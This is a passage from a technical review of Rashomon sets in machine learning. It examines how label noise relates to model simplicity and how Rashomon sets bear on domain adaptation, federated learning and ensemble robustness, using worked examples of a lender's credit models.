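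Semenova and colleagues argue that predictions about people often resemble the overlapping case. Whether someone reoffends depends on many small random events, whose sum tends towards a normal distribution, so they expect large Rashomon sets for recidivism and probably for loan defaults. In the one-feature model, however, the set is smallest at moderate overlap, and noise enlarges it substantially only when very little is predictable. The best of the models trained earlier on the FICO loan data had an error rate of about 26%, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.3 and a ratio of 0.24, barely above the minimum of 0.22.

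### From noise to a simpler hypothesis space

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* adds the analyst's behaviour to the explanation. In this 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Noise in the labels raises the variance of each model's loss.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between training and validation performance.
3. The analyst notices the gap and switches to a simpler hypothesis space, such as shallower trees.
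4. The simpler space has a larger Rashomon ratio, so an even simpler model may do equally well.

The first step follows from the formula for flipped labels. For a loss that counts mistakes, the variance is L(1 − L), which grows as L approaches one half. For the second step, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the true Rashomon set of a finite space has a generalisation gap of at most

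(2/3n)·ln(|R|/δ) + √( (2σ²/n)·ln(|R|/δ) ),

where |R| is the number of models in the set and σ² is the largest variance of the loss among them.

The variance effect is small for problems that are already noisy. For the lender with 400 good rules, now with 10,000 loans and δ = 0.05, the limit rises only from 0.020 to 0.021 if the clerk flips 20% of the labels. If the good rules had erred on 1% of loans, it would rise from 0.005 to 0.018. The limit also rises with the number of good models, so in this step a larger Rashomon set weakens the generalisation guarantee.

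Noise also makes learning harder for a simpler reason. It multiplies the differences in expected error rate between models by 1 − 2ρ, but does not reduce the random variation in a finite sample. The lender therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many loans to tell two rules apart as reliably as without noise, or 2.8 times as many at ρ = 0.2.

The experiments support the second and third steps. Semenova and colleagues added label noise to four data sets and trained CART decision trees on them. At a fixed depth, the gap between training and validation accuracy grew with the noise. As the noise increased, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees and fewer trees in boosted ensembles. A sensible analyst with noisy data would therefore probably choose a simpler hypothesis space.

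### Why simpler spaces have larger ratios

The fourth step rests on Proposition 6, which concerns full trees of depth d built from m yes-or-no features, where m is less than 2 to the power 2ᵈ. It makes two assumptions:

- In every tree in the Rashomon set, each leaf has at least θn more correctly classified training examples than misclassified ones, where θ is the tolerance and n the number of examples.
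- There are at least d "bad" features, and no tree that uses only these features is in the Rashomon set.

The conclusion is that the Rashomon ratio is smaller at depth d + 1 than at depth d. The first assumption means that reversing the label of any leaf would push a tree out of the set, so each good arrangement of splits has only one good labelling out of 2 to the power 2ᵈ. The second means that every good tree uses at least one good feature. The proof then takes the ratio to be

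(1 − α(d)) / 2^(2ᵈ),

where α(d) is the share of arrangements that use only bad features.

Semenova and colleagues consider both assumptions typical in practice, but the first is very restrictive. If a tree misclassifies 25% of the examples, its correct predictions exceed its errors by 50% of all examples. At a tolerance of 0.05, each leaf needs a surplus of 5% of all examples, so the tree can have at most ten leaves. That allows a full tree of depth three but not one of depth four. Noise makes the assumption harder to satisfy, since flipping 20% of the labels would cut the total surplus to 30% and the maximum to six leaves.

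The proof also relies on more than the second assumption, which is only that every tree in the set uses a good feature. It counts every tree that uses one, with its leaves labelled correctly, as a member of the set. But a tree with a good feature in one small branch and bad features elsewhere may perform poorly. The formula is therefore an upper bound on the ratio, and comparing the two depths would require a lower bound at depth d.

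Even if we accept the formula, the fall in the ratio comes entirely from the labels. Suppose three of ten features are good.

| Depth | Share of arrangements with a good feature | Ratio according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.0037 |
| 4 | 0.9995 | 0.000015 |

The share of arrangements with a good feature rises with depth, because deeper trees have more chances to include one. The Rashomon ratio falls because a deeper tree has more leaves to label correctly by chance. No learning algorithm labels leaves at random, so the falling ratio does not show that good models are easier to find in a simpler space.

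Semenova and colleagues ran the empirical test on 19 data sets. For 14 of them, they used TreeFARMS to list the good trees at depths one to seven. For six, they counted the prediction patterns of linear models with one to four features. They did this by first finding the examples that at least one near-optimal model misclassifies, since only these can create new patterns, and then searching the possible combinations. The ratios fell as the models became more complex, which confirms the fourth step as a statement about ratios. However, as with the Rashomon curve, the growth of the hypothesis space could explain the fall.

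### Ridge regression

The 2023 paper also has a direct proof that noise raises the ratio, for ridge regression with noisy features. Adding independent normal noise with variance λ to every feature has the same effect, on average, as raising the penalty on large weights from C to C + λ. The hypothesis space contains the weights that satisfy ωᵀω ≤ Lₘₐₓ/(C + λ), where Lₘₐₓ is the highest loss that the analyst would consider. The ratio for p features is then

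(θ/Lₘₐₓ)^(p/2) × ∏ᵢ √( (C + λ)/(σᵢ² + C + λ) ),

which increases with λ.

Semenova and colleagues note in an appendix that the Rashomon set gets smaller in this case. The earlier ellipse has an area of 0.157. If C = 1 and Lₘₐₓ = 25, the hypothesis space without noise has an area of 78.5, so the ratio is 0.002. With λ = 3, the set shrinks to 0.117, but the space shrinks to 19.6, so the ratio triples to 0.006. If the lender had kept every weight between −5 and 5 in both cases, the ratio would have fallen from 0.0016 to 0.0012.

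### Adding noise to real data

The most direct evidence that noise enlarges the set comes from an experiment with a fixed hypothesis space. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets, stopping earlier where the best accuracy was already low. They drew 25 noisy versions at each noise level and listed the good sparse trees of depth four. On average, the numbers of good trees and distinct patterns both rose with the noise. Even without added noise, hard problems such as COMPAS and FICO had more good trees than easy ones such as Car Evaluation.

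Pattern diversity is the average share of examples on which two patterns in the Rashomon set disagree. In experiments, it rose with noise on most data sets and stayed about the same on FICO and one other, perhaps because these two were already noisy. If a share aᵢ of the patterns classify example i correctly, the diversity is the average of 2aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) over all examples, so it cannot exceed one half.

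The theory for diversity is weaker than the measurements. For a best training error of L̂, the paper gives an upper bound of

2(L̂ + θ)(1 − L̂ − θ) + 2θ

and shows that this bound increases with label noise. A rising upper bound does not imply that the diversity itself rises, and at a tolerance of 0.05 the bound exceeds one half as soon as L̂ is above about 23%. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that they have no lower bound and that the link between noise and the Rashomon measures rests mainly on experiments.

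### Predicting simplicity from the noise level

The noise path does not predict how much simpler the models should become. Boner, Chen and colleagues address this in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (2024). They consider objectives that add a penalty to the error rate, such as λ for every leaf of a tree. With label noise, the objective for a model with k leaves is

(1 − 2ρ)L + ρ + λk = (1 − 2ρ)·[ L + λk/(1 − 2ρ) ] + ρ.

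Minimising this objective is the same as minimising the error on the real labels with a penalty of λ/(1 − 2ρ) per leaf. Noise raises this effective penalty because each leaf improves accuracy on the noisy labels by less, while λ stays the same.

Suppose the lender adds a penalty of 0.02 per leaf to each tree's error rate, and has one tree with four leaves and an error rate of 0.25 and another with two leaves and an error rate of 0.30. On the real outcomes, the larger tree scores 0.33 and the smaller one 0.34, where lower is better. With label noise of ρ = 0.2, the scores become 0.43 and 0.42, so the smaller tree now has the better score. Boner and colleagues prove in general that the best model on noisy labels is either exactly as complex and as accurate on the real labels as the best model without noise, or strictly simpler and less accurate on them.

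A related theorem covers the Rashomon set. Let Δ be how much worse the old best model now is than the new one, which is 0.01 in the example. If Δ is greater than 2ρθ, every model that enters the set because of the noise has more than (Δ/2ρ − θ)/λ fewer leaves than the old best model. If these two trees are the best on the real and noisy labels and the tolerance is 0.01, the difference must exceed 0.75 leaves, so every model that enters has at most three leaves.

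When the objective penalises leaves, noise does not always enlarge the Rashomon set. Noise widens the effective tolerance, which admits more trees, but it also raises the effective penalty per leaf, which excludes large ones. As ρ approaches one half, accuracy stops affecting which trees are in the set, and the set contains only trees whose total leaf penalty exceeds the smallest possible by at most the tolerance. With a penalty of 0.02 per leaf and a tolerance of 0.03, these are the trees with one or two leaves.

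Boner and colleagues tested the theory on four recidivism and four credit data sets, with up to 30% label noise. To approximate the average over all possible noise draws, they combined 250 noisy copies of each data set and found the best sparse tree for the combined data. As noise increased, the trees had fewer leaves, broadly matching the trees trained on the original labels with the higher penalty. Accuracy on the original test labels stayed stable. The match follows from the algebra once the noise is averaged out, so the experiment mainly confirms that the averaging works. An analyst has only one noisy data set, and Boner and colleagues warn that if it is small, its best tree may differ from the prediction.

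Across 23 real and synthetic data sets, the trees in the Rashomon sets also had fewer leaves as noise increased. The trees were already small. Boner and colleagues list trees that match black-box accuracy with only five leaves on COMPAS and FICO, and ten on a recidivism data set from the US National Institute of Justice.

For trees without a penalty, the argument uses each feature's AUC, the probability that the feature ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Flipping a fraction ρ of the labels shrinks the differences between AUCs by roughly the factor 1 − 2ρ, so more features come within a fixed margin of the best and count as good. If neighbouring AUCs differ by at most a fifth of the margin, flipping 8.4% of the labels is enough to add a good feature, provided that some features are still outside the margin. More trees then contain at least one good feature. The Rashomon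 set usually lies within this group of trees, but the group's growth does not prove that the set grows, for the same reason that Proposition 6 falls short.

Rudin concludes in *The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity* that adding complexity does not always help and that in many cases "it simply cannot work". The formula for flipped labels supports a narrower claim. Uniform label noise never changes which of two models has the lower true risk, so a complex model that is better on the real outcomes is still better on the noisy ones, but by a smaller margin. Whether that margin justifies the extra leaves depends on the penalty the analyst chooses and on whether there are enough data to detect the difference.

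The title's claim that simplicity can be inferred "without learning" also has a limit. An analyst who knows ρ can calculate that 20% noise multiplies the effective penalty by 1.67, but converting that into a number of leaves requires a tree trained on cleaner labels, which the analyst usually does not have.

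## Using Rashomon sets to analyse domain adaptation

Every result so far assumes that the lender's new loans come from the same distribution as its training loans. This assumption fails if the lender expands into another country. It then has many past loans from its home market, the source, but perhaps only applications with unknown outcomes from the new market, the target. Domain adaptation means training on a source to predict well on a different target.

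The Rashomon set matters here because models that are equally good on the source can differ greatly on the target. Few papers use Rashomon sets to study this problem, and work that applies the Rashomon ratio to it is hard to find. Coupkova and Boutin's theorem about random draws, which also appears in Coupkova's 2024 doctoral thesis at Purdue University, covers only a single data distribution. Any conclusion about a target from a ratio on the source must therefore rest mostly on the definitions.

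### A bound on the target risk

Most theory of domain adaptation builds on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. Let L_S(f) and L_T(f) be the error rates of a model f on the source and the target. Then every f in the hypothesis space satisfies

L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f) + d + λ.

The divergence d compares the two domains. For any two models, take the share of source examples on which they disagree and the share of target examples on which they disagree. The largest difference between these shares, over all pairs of models, is d. The joint risk λ is the lowest value of L_S(h) + L_T(h) that any single model h achieves. The proof takes three steps, with h* as the model that achieves λ:

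1. If f misjudges a target example, then either h* misjudges it too or the two models disagree on it. So L_T(f) is at most L_T(h*) plus the share of target examples on which they disagree.
2. This share is at most d larger than the share of source examples on which they disagree.
3. Whenever the two disagree on a source example, at least one of them is wrong, so that share is at most L_S(f) + L_S(h*).

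The lender can estimate L_S(f) from its past loans and d from applications alone, because d involves only predictions. But it needs outcomes from the new market to estimate λ.

If the source and target Rashomon sets anchored at η share a model, the joint risk λ is at most 2η. If they share none, every model has a risk above η on at least one of the domains, so λ is above η. The bound can therefore be small only if some model has a low risk on both domains.

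Suppose the credit bureau in the new country scores everyone one point higher, so that repayers have a mean score of 0 and defaulters a mean of 2, instead of −1 and 1. The threshold with the lowest joint risk is 0.5, which misclassifies 18.8% of applicants in each market, so λ is 0.375. The divergence d is 0.242. The lender's old threshold of 0 misclassifies 15.9% of applicants at home, so the bound on its target error is 0.78, which is worse than guessing. Its actual target error is 0.26.

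Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, acknowledge that λ can be far too pessimistic, especially when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. They point out that it can be replaced by the error of the source's ideal rule on the target or of the target's ideal rule on the source, whichever is smaller. In the example, this is 0.26. However, the source's ideal rule is the old threshold, and its error on the target is what the lender was trying to find out.

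### The overlap between source and target sets

A shift in the scores moves the Rashomon set without changing its size. At a tolerance of 0.05, the good thresholds run from −0.67 to 0.67 in the home market and from 0.33 to 1.67 in the new market. If all thresholds between −3 and 3 are considered, the Rashomon ratio is 0.22 in both markets. But only the thresholds from 0.33 to 0.67 are good in both, a quarter of those that are good in the home market.

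Call this quarter the overlap share, q. It is the probability that a model drawn from the source Rashomon set also lies in the target one. If the lender draws k source-good models independently from the reference distribution, the earlier reasoning about random draws applies with q in place of the Rashomon ratio. At least one of them is good on the target with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

For q = 0.25 and k = 11, this is about 96%. These formulas and the figures below are short derivations from the definitions, not published results.

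| Shift in scores | Ratio on source and on target | Overlap share q | Draws for a 95% chance | Target error of the old best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 4 | 18.8% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 11 | 26.1% |
| 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 47 | 30.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0 | impossible | 34.9% |

When the shift exceeds about 1.33, no threshold that is good on the source is also good on the target, although the Rashomon ratio is unchanged in both domains.

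Two Rashomon sets are guaranteed to overlap only if their ratios add up to more than 1, because the hypothesis space is then too small to hold both sets separately. If both ratios are 0.6, the sets share at least 20% of the space, so q is at least one third. The ratios for decision trees, around 10⁻³⁹, are far too small to guarantee any overlap.

The way the lender draws thresholds affects the overlap share much less than it affects the ratio, because q involves only models that are good on the source. For a shift of 1, the overlap share is between 0.22 and 0.25 under all five reference distributions from the earlier example.

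Whether the source data helped the lender again depends on an arbitrary choice of range. Of the thresholds that are good on the source, 25% are also good on the target. That is only slightly higher than the 22% of all thresholds from −3 to 3 that are good on the target, but more than three times the 7% of all thresholds from −10 to 10.

After drawing eleven models, the lender still has to find the good one, which requires loan outcomes from the new market. By the union bound, about 1,200 loans with known outcomes are enough to estimate all eleven error rates to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The same precision and confidence for all 6 × 10⁴⁹ trees of depth four would take about 23,700. If a quarter of the source-good trees were also good on the target, using the home market's data would therefore reduce the number of new outcomes needed by a factor of almost 20. A single threshold offers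 no such advantage, because the lender could fit a new one on the same 1,200 loans.

### When only the mix of applicants changes

The new bureau's scores have a different meaning, because someone with a score of 1 is less likely to default than someone with the same score at home. In the milder case of covariate shift, the mix of applicants changes but the probability of default for any given applicant does not. The lender can then draw a definite conclusion about the target from the source set.

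Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is how much more common applicants of type x are on the target than on the source, and suppose that it never exceeds W. The target risk is the source risk with each example weighted by w(x). No weight is larger than W, so

L_T(f) ≤ W · L_S(f).

Every model in the source's anchored set at η therefore lies in the target's anchored set at Wη. If the source set has a ratio of 0.2, the target set at the looser anchor has a ratio of at least 0.2. However, the looser anchor weakens the guarantee. With W = 2, a model with an error rate of 0.25 on the source is only guaranteed an error rate of at most 0.50 on the target.

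A version for excess risk is more useful. Suppose the hypothesis space contains the ideal rule, which predicts the more likely outcome for every applicant. On each type of applicant, any other rule is wrong at least as often as the ideal one, and the difference in error rate is the same in both markets. Excess risk in the target is therefore also at most W times excess risk in the source, so the source's Rashomon set at tolerance θ lies inside the target's at tolerance Wθ.

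Suppose a new branch accepts only people with scores above zero, who make up half of the home market. The density ratio is then 2 for them and 0 for everyone else, so W = 2. The threshold at 0.67 is 0.05 worse than the best at home and 0.10 worse at the branch, which is the most that the guarantee allows. The threshold at −0.67 is also 0.05 worse at home but is optimal at the branch, where the best rule is to predict default for everyone. At a tolerance of 0.05, about 85% of the thresholds that are good at home are also good at the branch.

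The guarantee fails if the target includes people with no counterpart in the source, since W is then infinite. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes two ways to relax the condition. One uses a kind of average of the density ratio instead of its maximum, and the other compares the domains over larger regions instead of single points. The paper's algorithm still needs most of the target to fall within the range of the source.

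### Comparing the domains over good models only

In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, d covers every pair of models in the hypothesis space, including many that the lender would never use. In *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020) argue that this overstates the target risk. They propose localised discrepancies, which compare the domains over only a restricted part of the space, and show that these can be much smaller and give tighter bounds.

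Wang and Mao restrict the comparison to models whose source risk is at most r. They call this group the Rashomon set, which is the source's anchored set in the terms used here.

In the lender's example, counting only thresholds between −0.67 and 0.67 lowers d from 0.242 to 0.031. The proof of the bound still holds, because the threshold with the lowest joint risk, 0.5, is in the set. The bound on the old threshold's target error falls from 0.78 to 0.56, and most of what remains is λ, which the restriction cannot lower.

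If the set is too small, it may exclude the best joint model and so raise the joint risk. With a shift of 2, for example, the best joint threshold is 1, which is outside the source set. The lowest joint risk within the set is 0.529, slightly above the 0.523 at the best threshold.

Wang and Mao's theorem for a model f in an anchored source set of its own has the form

L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f) + D_r(f)/C₁ + C₂·M_r(f) + λ_r.

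D_r(f) measures how well disagreements between f and the members of the set can distinguish the target from the source. M_r(f) is the largest expected disagreement on source data between f and any member of the set, and λ_r is the lowest joint risk within the set. C₁ and C₂ are positive constants that must satisfy a further condition.

As the set grows, D_r and M_r increase or stay the same, while λ_r decreases or stays the same. Once the set contains the best joint model, further growth can only loosen the bound or leave it unchanged. Under this theorem, a large source Rashomon set is therefore not an advantage in itself, and a set whose members all predict alike gives a better guarantee than a varied one.

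Wang and Mao suggest choosing r above λ, which guarantees that the Rashomon set includes the best joint model. For the shift of 1, this means r above 0.375 and thresholds from about −1.66 to 1.66. An r of 0.19 would be enough, but the lender can't know that without outcomes from the new market.

Wang and Mao tested their discrepancy measures on image recognition, for example by training on Amazon product pictures and testing on webcam photographs of similar objects. On Office-Home, a collection of 15,500 images in four styles, average accuracy was 46.1% for a standard network without adaptation, 68.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison and 70.2% for Wang and Mao's best version. On the smaller Office-31 collection, the figures were 76.1%, 89.5% and 90.1%. These results are evidence for the discrepancy measure more than for the role of the Rashomon set. Wang and Mao expect the trained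 model to end up in the set because the algorithm minimises source error, but the main experiments do not vary the set's size.

A model with low average risk on the source can still fail on one class. *Connecting sufficient conditions for domain adaptation* (2022) raises this objection to Zhang and colleagues' approach and instead requires low risk on every class. If 10% of borrowers in the home market default, a rule that never predicts default has a risk of 0.10 there and is in the anchored set at that level. In a market where half of the borrowers default, its risk is 0.50. The stricter requirement excludes this rule because it misclassifies every defaulter.

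### Models that differ only on new data

More data from the source domain can rule out models that looked good by luck, but it can't separate models that make the same predictions on everything the source contains. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) calls the first kind of multiplicity statistical and the second structural, and concludes that removing structural multiplicity requires different data or further assumptions, not just more data of the same kind.

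Suppose everyone with a high income in the original market owns a home and nobody else does. A rule based on income and a rule based on home ownership then agree on every past loan. If the new market has many poor homeowners, one rule may work there and the other fail, and more loans from the original market would not show which. The pattern Rashomon ratio makes this worse because it counts the two rules as one, discarding the difference that affects transfer.

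Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification, after a 2020 preprint by D'Amour and colleagues. In Zuin and Veloso's summary (*A 6 or a 9?*, 2025), repeating a training procedure can produce many models with the same test performance that behave very differently in use, even if only the random seed changes. Coupkova and Boutin note that the examples came from computer vision, medical imaging and language processing, and that large Rashomon sets may explain them. The networks in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, whose ranking changed from one held-out data set to another, are a later example.

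Zuin and Veloso propose using this as a warning system. If models from the Rashomon set agree on a new case, the lender can trust the prediction, and if they disagree, the case probably comes from a different distribution. The system doesn't require outcomes from the target domain.

Whenever two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so two models that disagree on 40% of target cases cannot both have an error rate below 20%. But two models can also agree and both be wrong. When the lender's scores shift by 2, the thresholds at −0.67 and 0.67 disagree on only 17% of applicants in the new market, compared with 32% in the home market, yet every threshold that was good in the home market now misclassifies between 32% and 48% of applicants. The check is more likely to work with models that rely on different features, which is how Zuin and Veloso use it, because a change in one feature then affects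 only some of the models.

### Evidence from real data

A direct test would measure the Rashomon ratio on many source domains and check whether larger ratios go with better results on separate target domains. None of the studies described here does this, though one recent study measures something close to the overlap share, and Zuin and Veloso report ratios together with results on artificially altered data.

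#### Overlap between federated clients

In federated learning, clients such as banks or hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client has its own distribution, so a model that is near-optimal for one may not be for another. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, define three sets for this setting:

- The global set contains the models whose performance, averaged over clients, is within the tolerance of a baseline model's.
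- The t-agreement set contains the models that meet the tolerance for at least a share t of the clients. With t = 1, it is the intersection of all the clients' own sets.
- Each client's individual set contains the models that meet the tolerance on its own data.

A pair of models can meet a tolerance on average but exceed it for one client. In their example, two models differ in accuracy by 0.001 for two clients and by 0.003 for a third, which has a quarter of the data. The weighted average difference is 0.0015, which is within the global tolerance of 0.002, but the third client's difference is not.

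Heilmann and colleagues used Dutch census data, American income data and handwritten digits, and divided each among simulated clients, usually 20, with different data distributions. For each configuration they trained 400 models that differed in random starting weights, number of training rounds and number of clients per round. They built the Rashomon sets for accuracy tolerances from 0 to 0.04.

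On the income data, the global set contained models at a tolerance of only 0.004, but the set requiring 90% agreement among clients was empty at every tolerance up to 0.04. On the Dutch data, requiring 90% agreement also left no models when there were 10, 40 or 50 clients. A set can therefore contain many models that perform well on average but none that suits nearly every client, like the two markets that had equal ratios but no shared thresholds.

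Heilmann and colleagues interpret an empty set as proof that the clients' distributions are incompatible, but the experiment does not show this, because a model outside the 400 might have met the condition. The study also does not test transfer to a new domain, since the clients that evaluated the models could also take part in training them. Its ratios are hard to interpret because Heilmann and colleagues suggest that a small ratio may mean a harder problem, yet they found higher ratios on the digits and attribute this to the problem's greater complexity.

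#### The Rashomon Ensemble

Zuin and Veloso combine varied members of the Rashomon set in the hope that some will keep working when the data change. Their method, the Rashomon Ensemble, works as follows:

1. Train many decision trees, each on a random subset of the features.
2. Keep the trees that perform about as well as a reference model.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each tree's predictions, and group trees with similar explanations.
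4. Choose a representative from each group, favouring trees that react differently when the data contain added noise, and improve it by adding features.
5. Combine the representatives' predictions.

Their abstract reports AUROC improvements of more than 0.20 where the Rashomon ratio is large. AUROC is the AUC measure from the discussion of noise, applied to a model's predictions. They trained 100,000 trees for each of nine public data sets, and the ratio is the share of these trees that match the reference model. The table compares the ensemble with the best of eight other methods on each data set.

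| Data set | Rashomon ratio | Best other method | Rashomon Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 83.2% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Heart | 50.3% | 0.834 | 0.839 |
| WDBC (breast cancer) | 21.5% | 0.975 | 0.974 |
| MAGIC (telescope) | 19.4% | 0.897 | 0.848 |
| Diabetes | 17.4% | 0.619 | 0.618 |
| APS (truck failures) | 12.4% | 0.888 | 0.911 |
| Wine | 8.9% | 0.804 | 0.805 |
| MADELON (artificial) | below 0.5% | 0.852 | 0.746 |
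| Speed Dating | below 0.5% | 0.801 | 0.632 |

None of these gains is close to 0.20. The largest gain over the best other method is 0.023, on the truck data. The largest gain over the weakest method is 0.152, on MADELON, where the ratio is tiny, and it is at most 0.091 on the seven data sets with larger ratios. Comparing with the best of eight other methods, chosen after seeing the results, is a strict test, but the gain over CatBoost, a widely used boosting method, is also never above 0.023.

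The table better supports the opposite claim, that the method does badly when the ratio is tiny. On MADELON and Speed Dating, fewer than 500 of the 100,000 trees qualified, and the ensemble was worse by 0.106 and 0.169. Zuin and Veloso point out that having so few trees made the groups of explanations unrepresentative. This explains why their method needs many good trees, but it gives little evidence about whether a large ratio helps other methods.

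To test robustness, Zuin and Veloso added increasingly strong random noise to the features or shuffled between 10% and 90% of the values. Over 30 repetitions, the ensemble did best in most of these cases, including on MAGIC, where other methods had beaten it on unaltered data. The noise test is limited evidence of robustness, though, because it resembles the method's own use of added noise to choose its trees. The tests also can't show whether robustness depends on the ratio, because they leave out MADELON and Speed Dating, and the five data sets they include all have ratios above 12%.

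Zuin and Veloso also applied the method to surface defects at a stainless steel plant. They sampled about 1.05 million models, of which 6% outperformed a model with all the features. Metallurgists then discarded patterns that made no physical sense, such as raising the carbon content so much that the product would be a different type of steel. The plant adopted the most relevant of the remaining patterns as production rules in 2019 and 2020, and the occurrence of one type of defect fell from 49% to 3%. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of other changes at the plant. The choice of which good models to trust under new conditions also depended partly on the metallurgists' judgement.
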